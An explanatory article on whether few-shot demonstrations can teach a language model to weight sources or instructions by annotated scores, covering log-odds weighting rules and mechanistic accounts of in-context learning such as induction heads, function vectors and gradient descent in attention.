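# Can examples in a prompt teach a language model to weight information by annotated scores?

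## What does it mean to weight information by an annotated score?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a likely continuation of it. Besides a question, a prompt can include documents from a search engine, instructions from several people, output from other programs and worked examples. These materials rarely deserve equal trust, and the person or software that assembles the prompt often has information about which deserve more. They can pass this on to the model by attaching an annotated score to each item. An annotated score is a number or graded label, such as "reliability: 0.9" next to a document or "priority 2" next to an instruction. A model weights information by annotated scores when the score on an item determines how much that item affects the answer.

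A developer can explain the scores to the model in words, or give it examples in the prompt where higher-scored items count for more, hoping it will treat new items the same way. If the model can learn this from examples alone, the learning is unusual because processing the examples doesn't permanently change the model.

### Learning from a prompt

What a model does with a text depends on its parameters, the numbers inside the network. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training sets these numbers: the training software has the network predict some text, measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. One such shift is a gradient update, and training consists of a great many. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model by the same means, usually with data for one particular job. Brown, Mann and colleagues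 (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the typical requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. (Engineers often call the parameters "weights", which invites confusion. Weight in the ordinary sense, how much one piece of information moves the model's answer, is a different thing.)

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a deployed model does not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense when it generates text, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. Its behaviour can still change with the content of the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The prompt may include demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its output, such as an English word followed by its French translation. After several of these and then an English word alone, a capable model will usually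 supply the French. Brown and colleagues named the types of prompt by the number of demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt holds as many as will fit, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100. Newer models accept far longer prompts, and many-shot prompting uses hundreds of demonstrations or more. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of how a prompt can alter the model's computation without changing its parameters.

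Researchers disagree about how much a model learns during in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as a way to activate knowledge the model acquired in training. Dherin and colleagues describe models as picking up patterns from the prompt, even patterns that were absent from training. Brown and colleagues left the question open in a footnote when they introduced their terms. The difference matters in practice for annotated scores, because a model that already associates "reliability: 0.9" with trustworthiness may behave well after ten demonstrations even though it didn't need them.

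### What a score can express

The same number can stand for quite different things, and the right way to use it varies accordingly.

In the simplest interpretation, a score is the probability that a source is right, so a source with reliability 0.9 gives the correct answer nine times in ten. How informative a score is also depends on the number of possible answers. A source that is right half the time is useless on a yes/no question but fairly informative on a question with four options.

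A score can instead express precision, meaning how narrow a range a measurement or estimate leaves open. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) ask models to predict the next number in a series whose values scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. The prompt may include a sentence saying that the mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. Precision is the inverse of the squared standard deviation, so this sentence carries as much information about the mean as (60/30)² = 4 numbers from the series. If it gave a standard deviation of 10, it would carry as much as 36 numbers. The best prediction is an average of 510 and the mean of the observed numbers, each weighted by its precision. If four numbers from the series average 540, the best prediction is 525 when the sentence gives a standard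 deviation of 30, and 513 when it gives 10.

A precise description can still be about the wrong task. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat reliability, the probability that a description concerns the right task, as separate from precision. They measure a description's worth by its effective sample size, the number of demonstrations that would reduce the error by as much. In a version of the problem with five unknown quantities, a description that certainly applies is worth 5.9 demonstrations when it specifies each quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and about 106 when the standard deviation is 0.1. If the description has a 10 percent chance of concerning some other task, the same gain in precision raises its worth only from 4.1 to 4.7, because without any demonstrations there is no way to tell whether it applies. A prompt that labels both properties "confidence" leaves out information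 that an ideal reasoner would need.

Scores on demonstrations usually measure quality. For example, a rater might give one sample translation 9 out of 10 and another 4. There is no agreed way to convert such ratings into weights. Probability theory specifies how to weight a source with reliability 0.9 against one with reliability 0.6, but not whether the better translation should count twice as much as the worse one, or whether the model should imitate the first and treat the second as an example of what to avoid.

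Priority is different again, because an instruction is neither true nor false. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts with conflicting instructions, each with its own priority number. For example, one instruction asks for code indented with tabs and another for code indented with two spaces. The instruction with the higher priority overrides the other. The instructions are not averaged, and ten low-priority requests for tabs do not outweigh one high-priority request for spaces.

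### From score to weight

A weighting rule is the function that turns an annotated score into a weight. The rule for priorities is simple. When instructions conflict, the one with the highest priority gets all the weight. The rule for probabilities is less obvious, and intuition can be wrong even in a small case.

Suppose three independent sources answer a yes/no question, with yes and no equally likely beforehand. One source, with reliability 0.9, answers yes. The other two, each with reliability 0.6, answer no. If the truth is yes, the chance of these replies is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is therefore four times as likely as no, so its probability is 0.8. Adding up the raw scores gives the opposite answer, with 0.9 for yes and 1.2 for no.

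Odds give the same result with less work. The odds that a source is right are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, which is 9 for the strong source and 1.5 for each weak one. The odds of independent sources multiply, so the two weak sources together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for no. The combined odds favour yes by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1. Log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, can be added instead of multiplied. In natural logarithms, the strong source contributes 2.20 towards yes, and the weak ones contribute 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, towards no. The difference is 1.39 in favour of yes, which is the logarithm of 4.

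The weight of a source with reliability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes has a lower probability of error if the sources err independently and the two answers start out equally likely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining several language models' answers to a two-option question.

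The formula gives a weight of zero to a source with reliability 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because reversing the answers of a source that is wrong nine times in ten makes it as useful as one that is right nine times in ten. The weight rises steeply near certainty, more than doubling from 2.20 at a reliability of 0.9 to 4.60 at 0.99. Adding raw scores instead goes wrong mainly at the bottom of the scale, where a source that guesses at random still gets a weight of 0.5. Any two sources with reliabilities above 0.5 have scores that sum to more than 1, so under that rule they would always outweigh a single opponent, however reliable.

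Subtracting 0.5 from every score beforehand fixes the example, giving 0.4 for yes and 0.2 for no. Berend and Kontorovich analyse this simpler weight for cases where the reliabilities are rough estimates from a few trials. They point out that it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert, because the weight cannot exceed 0.5, while the log-odds keep growing.

The probability of yes depends on whether the replies are independent and on how likely yes was beforehand. If one of the two doubters copied the other, their replies count as one, the odds become 9 to 1.5, and the probability of yes rises to 0.86. If the odds were 4 to 1 against yes beforehand, three independent replies only bring them to even. Log-odds make it easy to adjust for the prior, because each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount whatever the prior is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language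 Models* (2026) uses this property in a game with two urns. A reporter draws a chip from an unknown urn and announces its colour, truthfully 80 percent of the time, and the model must judge which urn it came from. If one urn held only red chips and the other only blue, a report of red would favour the red urn by 4 to 1. If the urns held 70 and 30 percent red chips, the same report would favour the mostly red urn by only 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.6 to 1. The reporter's reliability about the chip limits how much the report can reveal about the urn. The same difficulty arises when a score in a prompt rates a source's honesty but the question is about something for which the source had only weak evidence.

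The weight also depends on the number of answer options. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), which studies how hints sway models on four-choice questions, gives the weight for a source that is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. The weight is log(3r/(1 − r)), which is zero at r = 25 percent. A source with reliability 0.6 has a weight of 1.50, compared with 0.41 on a yes/no question. Two such sources that agree on an answer have a combined weight of 3.01, slightly below the 3.30 of a single 0.9 source. The gap is much wider in the yes/no example, which has the same annotated scores.

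### Order and size

If the best source's reliability in the yes/no example falls from 0.9 to 0.65, the ranking of the three sources stays the same, but the balance of evidence changes. The table lists four rules that a person might reasonably mean by asking a model to "trust higher-scored sources more".

| Weighting rule | Yes from 0.9; no from 0.6 and 0.6 | Yes from 0.65; no from 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
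| Count the votes | No | No |
| Add the raw scores | No (0.9 against 1.2) | No (0.65 against 1.2) |
| Follow the highest score | Yes | Yes |
| Add the log-odds | Yes (probability of yes 0.80) | No (probability of yes 0.45) |

Following the highest score uses only the order of the scores. Adding log-odds uses their size, and its answer changes when the best source's reliability drops below about 0.69. Counting votes ignores the scores. That is right when all sources are equally reliable and the other conditions hold, but *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that it can fail when reliabilities or starting probabilities are unequal, errors are lopsided, or some mistakes are worse than others. The paper constructs a case in which two sites recommend one experiment, a third site recommends another, and applying Bayes' rule leads to the third site's choice.

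Priority numbers indicate only order, so the gaps between them have no meaning. Zhang and colleagues use two formats. In one, instructions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the lowest number takes precedence. In the other, they have values such as 82, 61 and 40, and the highest takes precedence. To test whether a model uses only the order, the researchers shift each value in the second format by up to three points while keeping the ranking intact. If it does, its results should pass or fail exactly as before, apart from noise between runs. A model should respond to a shift of the same size in reliability scores, because going from 0.95 to 0.98 more than doubles the odds.

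### Recognising, following, learning

A model can give more weight to higher-scored items without having learned to do so from the examples in its prompt. Star ratings, confidence levels and reliability figures are common in ordinary text, so the model may have learned their usual meaning in training. It may also follow a rule stated in the prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a prompt instructing the model to update its answer "significantly" for highly reliable sources, "moderately" for middling ones and "minimally" for the rest. These adverbs set the order of the updates but leave their sizes to the model. The examples have taught the model how to use the scores only if it derives the rule from them. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) draws a related distinction, for machines that learn from being shown a task, between selecting a familiar routine,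 combining familiar rules and inferring a new rule.

The most basic experiment changes only the score. Guo and colleagues attach the same hint to the same question under nine different accuracy figures, from 0 to 100 percent. Raising the figure from 5 to 95 percent should increase an ideal reasoner's log-odds for the suggested answer by 5.89. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) does something similar with track records. Two men in a fictional river village have forecast the water level for twenty weeks, one correctly 18 times and the other 10 times. The model rates the same claim twice, once attributed to each man. Because the men are fictional, the model has no prior information about either of them.

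A more precise description is normally also more accurate, so a model could benefit from it while ignoring the stated precision. To control for this, Nguyen and colleagues also present descriptions that are actually worth 36 observations as worth 4. A model that uses the stated number should then rely on them less.

All these designs measure how the answer changes, because an answer by itself does not reveal the weights behind it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with coin tosses. An observer who initially considers every possible bias equally likely and has seen k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues append the same new tosses to different starting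 evidence and compare how strongly the old evidence and the new tosses each influence the final prediction. This lets them express the old evidence as a number of tosses, which for an ideal reasoner is n.

If a model's answer moves when a score changes, the score has influence, but this doesn't show where the influence comes from. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the score's familiar meaning, and research on ordinary labels shows ways to do this. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They drew a new assignment for every prompt because they had found that even digits carry associations ("0" leans negative). In another condition, they kept the normal labels but assigned them to the demonstrations at random, so any remaining success had to come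 from recognising the task. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels, calling positive reviews negative and the reverse, and graded the answers by the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that learns the swapped meaning therefore scores below 50 percent, and one that learns it perfectly scores zero.

The table below lists the predicted results of applying these manipulations to scores. Each column describes an idealised model with only one of the three abilities.

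| Prompt | Only recognises labels | Only follows stated rules | Only learns from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scores; no rule in words; no demonstrations | Favours the higher score | Ignores the scores | Ignores the scores |
| Meaningless symbols as scores; rule in words; no demonstrations | Ignores the scores | Favours the item the rule picks out | Ignores the scores |
| Meaningless symbols as scores; demonstrations only | Ignores the scores | Ignores the scores | Favours the symbols that won in the demonstrations |
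| Familiar scores on a reversed scale; demonstrations only | Favours the higher score | Ignores the scores | Favours the lower score |

Real models will have all three abilities to some degree, so actual results should fall between the columns. The prompt's wording also matters. Both formats that Zhang and colleagues use include a sentence explaining which number takes priority, so a model that gives priority to low numbers there has followed a stated rule, and its success isn't evidence that it learned from examples.

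When scores are symbols with no order, a model can learn from demonstrations that an item marked "@" beats an item marked "#" by memorizing each symbol separately, without learning a function from scores to weights. To show that it has learned a weighting rule, the model must handle a score that no demonstration contained, which requires an ordered scale.

Testing a model with a reversed scale doesn't settle whether it can learn a weighting rule from a prompt. People rank competitors with 1 as the best and rate films with 10 as the best, so a model trained on human text has met both conventions. When it switches to "lower is better" after a few demonstrations, it may only be choosing between two conventions from its training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility with their own symbols, where the model might map the new pattern back onto concepts from training, which would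 make the apparent learning an advanced form of recognition. A rule that matches no common convention, such as one in which items scored near the middle count most, would be harder to explain this way. Even then, a few demonstrations may fit several rules at once, just as vote-counting and raw addition give the same verdicts in the three-source example.

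## How can examples in a prompt change behaviour when no parameter changes?

A model with fixed parameters can still give different answers to different prompts, just as a spreadsheet formula gives different results when the cells change. Most language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Examples in the prompt affect the answer through attention, and researchers have proposed several accounts of how.

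The accounts make different predictions about annotated scores. For example, a prompt might contain ten demonstrations, each with two documents that disagree, one labelled "trust 9" and the other "trust 2". In every demonstration, the answer agrees with the document labelled 9. The prompt ends with a new question and documents labelled 7 and 4.

### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In language models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The final vector of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

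To perform attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of parameters, which gives a query, a key and a value. The update of a token then takes three steps:

1. The layer compares the token's query with the key of each available token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum, here called the match, is large when query and key point in similar directions.
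2. It takes the exponential of each match (after dividing by a constant) and divides the results by their total. This operation, the softmax, produces positive shares that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values according to these shares and adds the average to the token's vector.

Suppose two earlier tokens have the values 10 and 20, and their matches are 2.2 and 0. The exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 11. If a different prompt makes the matches equal, the average becomes 15, even though the parameters are the same. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) compares this calculation to Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistical method that predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of known cases, with more weight on similar cases.

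Each layer has several attention heads, which perform these steps in parallel with different matrices, so one head can match on spelling and another on meaning. In a prompt with annotated scores, the "9" in "trust 9" is a separate token from the document it describes, so it can change the document's influence only if some layer first combines the two. If the label comes after the document, the document's tokens cannot receive information from it, but later tokens can still use information from both.

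### Continuing earlier patterns

The simplest account is that the model finds a similar passage earlier in the prompt and repeats what came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to attention heads called induction heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, an induction head makes B more probable the next time A appears. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token into the model's representation of the next token, so the representation of B records that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head uses this record to attend to B and raise its probability. This works even for random tokens, so it does not depend on memorised phrases.

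Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability). At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models, which normally cannot form them, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage. The researchers had no removal experiments for the largest models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

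Some induction heads match on more than identical tokens. The researchers gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The digit indicates which of four categories the line belongs to, based on whether it pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, one head directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category.

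A head of this kind could handle the trust labels by similarity. If the network represents 7 as close to 9, and 4 as close to 2, a new pair labelled 7 and 4 resembles the demonstrations, and the answer will follow the document labelled 7. The prediction is less clear for labels of 8 and 7, because both resemble the 9. The head would also continue accidental patterns. If the document labelled 9 always came first, "follow the first document" would fit the demonstrations equally well. Olsson and colleagues show this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. As induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

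Later work supports the mechanism but narrows its role. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the prompt's length. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences, and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, predicting such sequences depends heavily on finding earlier occurrences, and results differ on ordinary few-shot tasks.

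### A compact representation of the task

In a few-shot prompt, some attention heads produce a summary of the task. Two research groups discovered these summaries independently and called them function vectors and task vectors. To find the heads responsible, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffle the capitals among the countries in a prompt and replace the head's output with the average. If the correct capital becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Adding a function vector to the model's calculations can make it perform the task without any demonstrations. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads with the largest effect attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations. Only some of them are induction heads.

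*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts with ten demonstrations each. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. Disabling induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

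Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict between their findings and those of Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure. Induction heads matter more for the advantage at the 500th token, whereas function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. The two types also behave somewhat alike, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but the reverse never happens. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one.

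If the ten trust demonstrations produced a vector for "follow the higher number", the model could apply it to labels of 7 and 4, or of 8 and 7, without finding a similar earlier pair. But researchers have studied function vectors with tasks that language models already learn in training, such as forming plurals, past tenses and capitals, so the vector may only select an existing skill. The experiments don't show whether the same heads could encode a weighting rule that was new to the model.

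### Choosing among tasks from training

The idea of selecting an existing skill is central to the Bayesian account, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to work by Xie and colleagues in 2022. It treats the task as an unknown that the model infers from the demonstrations. Training provides a range of possible tasks, each with a prior probability. The demonstrations change these probabilities, and the model averages over the tasks:

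P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | demonstrations),

where the sum runs over all tasks. The parameters encode the tasks and their prior probabilities, so they can stay fixed while the answer changes.

Suppose, for example, that the prior odds are 19 to 1 that a higher trust number means more trust rather than less, and that a demonstration follows the correct convention nine times in ten. Each demonstration whose answer follows the lower-scored information multiplies the odds for "lower is better" by 9. After one such demonstration the odds are still about 2 to 1 against it, and after two they are about 4 to 1 in favour. A stranger rule, such as "scores near the middle count most", might start at 10,000 to 1 against. It would take five demonstrations that fit this rule and contradict the usual one to make it the more likely of the two, and no number of demonstrations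 would be enough if its prior probability were zero.

On this account, the ten demonstrations in which 9 beats 2 hardly change the model's behaviour, because they match the convention the model would most likely have followed without them. Demonstrations change behaviour most when they support a familiar but less common convention. Experiments with random or swapped labels test this account in language models. The influence of training is easy to see in transformers trained from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks trained with partly unreliable task descriptions still discounted the descriptions when all of them were reliable.

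Evidence for function vectors is compatible with the Bayesian account, because that account describes the result of the calculation and attention heads are part of how a network might carry it out.

### Learning during the forward pass

A more ambitious account is that a transformer can run a learning algorithm during its forward pass, the single run of calculations that leads from the prompt to a prediction. Much of this research follows a set-up that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers train a transformer from scratch on prompts made of number pairs (x, y). In each prompt, a new random function, such as a line with a random slope, determines every y from its x. The network has to predict y for a final x. The slope changes with every prompt, so the network cannot memorise it, and training can only teach the network a method for finding it.

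von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that one attention layer can carry out one step of such a method. Take N demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model that predicts y as wx, with an unknown slope w. The squared error, averaged over the demonstrations and halved for convenience, is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Its derivative with respect to w is (1/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, this equals −(1/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ. A gradient step moves w against the derivative by a step size η, which gives

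w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ.

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

A linear attention layer is an attention layer without the softmax. Its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢq), the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. If the query q is x, the key kᵢ is xᵢ and the value vᵢ is (η/N)yᵢ, this is the same expression. With several inputs, each product xᵢx becomes a sum of products, and the result still holds.

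For example, if the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.4, the gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Linear attention gives the same prediction, 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The slope of 2 exists only as part of a sum that the layer computes from the prompt, not among the network's parameters. A further layer can take another gradient step using the errors that remain after the previous one.

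To test whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten demonstrations and ten inputs. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, including on data outside the training range. After a correction for scale, the trained parameters closely matched the ones the researchers had derived. Five-layer networks did better than five plain gradient steps, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs described them well. When each x and y were separate tokens, a two-layer network first copied each pair into one token and then took one gradient step. The copying resembles the first half of an induction circuit.

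For the trust labels, let x be the trust number of the first document minus that of the second. Let y be 1 if the answer follows the first document and −1 if it follows the second. In all ten demonstrations x is 7 or −7, and y has the same sign, so the best-fitting slope is 1/7. For a new pair in which the first document is labelled 7 and the second 4, x is 3 and the prediction is 3/7, a moderate preference for the first document. If the answers in the demonstrations had followed the document with the lower number, the slope would be −1/7. A network that worked like this would learn the direction of the scale from the prompt and apply it to scores that no demonstration contained. It would also need earlier layers to convert the text into a difference between scores, a step that von Oswald and colleagues' networks did not need.

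Mixed demonstrations would help distinguish this account from the Bayesian one. If the higher number wins in seven demonstrations and the lower in three, the slope falls to 40 percent of its previous size. A Bayesian model with the assumptions above would attribute the three exceptions to chance and still assign a probability close to 1 that higher is better, because the surplus of four demonstrations multiplies the odds by 9⁴ = 6,561.

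Other researchers dispute that the algorithm is gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may not find an algorithm even if suitable parameters for it exist. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a faster, second-order method that also uses the curvature of the error. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a small transformer that computes the best-fitting line directly from a formula. It was trained to reproduce the formula's own answer, which made this solution easier to find. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to curves. Earlier layers compute powers of x, and a linear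 attention layer then uses them to approximate the best fit.

These networks differ greatly from language models. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that standard transformers have softmax attention, feed-forward networks and a fixed reading direction, and that it is unclear whether results from simplified networks carry over. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

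Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) show in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* that prompting a language model does not have the same effect as a gradient update to its parameters. A model with a billion parameters answered 87.7 percent of questions about a passage correctly when the passage was in the prompt, but only 47.3 percent after one gradient update on the passage instead. Special training raised the second figure to between 58.6 and 72.0 percent, depending on which parameters the update could change. This doesn't refute von Oswald and colleagues, whose gradient step changes the slope of a small regression inside the forward pass and leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

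### Adding the score to the calculation

The derivation needs only one change to include annotated scores. Let sᵢ be the score of demonstration i, and let g be the weighting rule, so that g(sᵢ) is the demonstration's weight. The weighted error is

L(w) = ½ Σ g(sᵢ)(wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

A gradient step from zero now gives w = η Σ g(sᵢ)xᵢyᵢ, and the prediction is

wx = η Σ g(sᵢ)yᵢ(xᵢx).

Linear attention weights each demonstration by g(sᵢ) if the demonstration's value is ηg(sᵢ)yᵢ instead of ηyᵢ. Softmax attention can apply the same weight by multiplying the exponential of each match by g(sᵢ) before computing the shares, which is the same as adding log g(sᵢ) to the match.

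In the simplest case, every x is 1 and the task is to estimate a single number from the values 10 and 20. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 1, the gradient step gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. With equal weights of 0.5, it gives 15. The table shows the estimates that other weighting rules produce from the same scores. Each estimate is the weighted sum divided by the total weight, and the softmax does this division automatically.

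| Weighting rule | Weight of 10 (score 0.9) | Weight of 20 (score 0.1) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Use the raw score, s | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Use the odds, s/(1 − s) | 9 | 0.11 | 10.12 |
| Use only the highest score | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Reverse the scale, 1 − s | 0.1 | 0.9 | 19 |

The attention layer can carry out any of these rules equally well. The calculation takes g as given and includes no mechanism for choosing it.

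### Networks trained to weight their examples

It makes sense to weight examples differently when some are noisier than others. If two measurements have standard deviations of 1 and 3, weighting them by precision (the inverse of the variance) gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the example above.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the noise level differs between prompts but is the same for all examples within a prompt. In one experiment, each prompt has 20 examples and a noise level of 1 or 3. The networks have to estimate the noise level from the examples, and they are compared with a regression formula that is given the true level. The variant of gradient descent that described von Oswald and colleagues' networks performs poorly here because it cannot adapt to the full range of noise levels. To succeed, a network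 must adjust for how reliable the examples are as a group, but it doesn't have to treat some examples as more reliable than others.

Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, study gated linear attention, a family of architectures that do weight examples individually. The family includes variants of the language models Mamba and RWKV. The network reads the prompt from start to end and keeps a running sum of what the examples contribute. At each new token it computes a gate, in the simplest case a single number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the existing sum by it before adding the token's own contribution. A gate of 0.25 reduces the influence of everything before it to a quarter. The weight of an example is the product of all later gates. Li and colleagues prove that, with attention matrices of a certain form, one layer performs one gradient step on a weighted squared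 error. Several layers perform several steps.

In their experiments, a prompt contained two blocks of examples from different regression tasks, followed by a question from a third task. One block's task was more closely related to the question's task than the other's. The researchers' formula gives each example a weight proportional to the correlation between its task and the question's task when the two blocks' tasks are unrelated to each other, the blocks are equally long, and the inputs are independent with equal variance. Under these conditions, an example from a task with a correlation of 0.8 should count four times as much as one from a task with a correlation of 0.2.

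The trained networks reached the lowest error possible with a single weighted step when each block ended with a special marker token, and did worse without the markers. The markers thus worked much like annotated scores whose meaning the networks had learned in training.

The simple gate cannot exceed 1, so it can reduce the weight of earlier examples but never raise it, and later examples always count at least as much as earlier ones. When the more relevant block came first, the networks did not reach the lowest possible error. Giving each coordinate of the vector its own gate solved the problem. A single layer with the simple gate therefore has more difficulty when a prompt lists its most reliable examples first.

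Xia and colleagues apply weighting to a much larger network and to real data. They start from TabPFN-3.5, a transformer that predicts entries in a table using the other rows as context. Some rows may be missing for systematic reasons, for example when people with high incomes skip a question. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each remaining row by the inverse of its chance of being complete. A row with a one in four chance counts four times, for itself and for three similar rows that are missing. Xia and colleagues multiply the exponential of each match by this weight in every attention head.

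The formula by itself made little difference on missing-data problems. On 110 real datasets in which missingness depended on both the inputs and the outcome, the average error was 0.583 standard deviations without weights and 0.580 with them. Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 12,800 simulated datasets with weights, and the error fell to 0.547. With the weights switched off, the fine-tuned network's error was 0.591, so the improvement required both the weights and the fine-tuning. One likely reason the formula did little by itself is that the original network had never learned to work with weighted averages.

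The improvement carried over to a different type of problem, choosing medical and other treatments from the results of randomised experiments. Here the formula alone sometimes helped more. In one of seven versions of the problem, it provided about two thirds of the total gain before any fine-tuning.

### Where the weighting rule comes from

These results prove that a transformer can represent a rule that turns an annotation into influence, and that training can find suitable parameters. They do not show that a pretrained language model learns an arbitrary rule from a few demonstrations. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned what the markers meant through gradient updates on many prompts. In Xia and colleagues' network, the researchers chose the rule, and the weight enters the attention formula as a number. A language model receives the score as text and must infer the rule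 g from the demonstrations if the prompt doesn't state it.

A demonstration can supply some of this information. If it shows the values 10 and 20 with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the answer 11, then g(0.9) must be nine times g(0.1). An answer of 10.12 would mean that g(0.9) is about eighty times g(0.1). A model trained on both rules could choose between them after this single demonstration, as the Bayesian account describes. For an unfamiliar rule, the model would have to fit g as an unknown curve to the ratios implied by the demonstrations. Small transformers can fit curves when the points are given directly as pairs of numbers, but here each demonstration provides only the ratio of g at two scores, and neither answer gives any information about g(0.5).

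## What do few-shot experiments show that examples teach?

Most evidence on what language models learn from demonstrations comes from tasks simpler than weighting sources. A typical demonstration pairs a short text with a label, such as a film review with "positive". Researchers alter the demonstrations, for instance by attaching wrong labels, and see how this affects the model's answers. If the answers stay the same, the model did not need the altered part.

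### The first few-shot results

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets. On TriviaQA, which consists of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer from memory, it got 64.3 percent right with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one demonstration and 71.2 percent with as many as would fit. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage and scores answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. On both tests, the first demonstration produced more than half of the gain.

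Across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more accuracy from demonstrations in the prompt than smaller models did. Demonstrations helped little on some tasks, including ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

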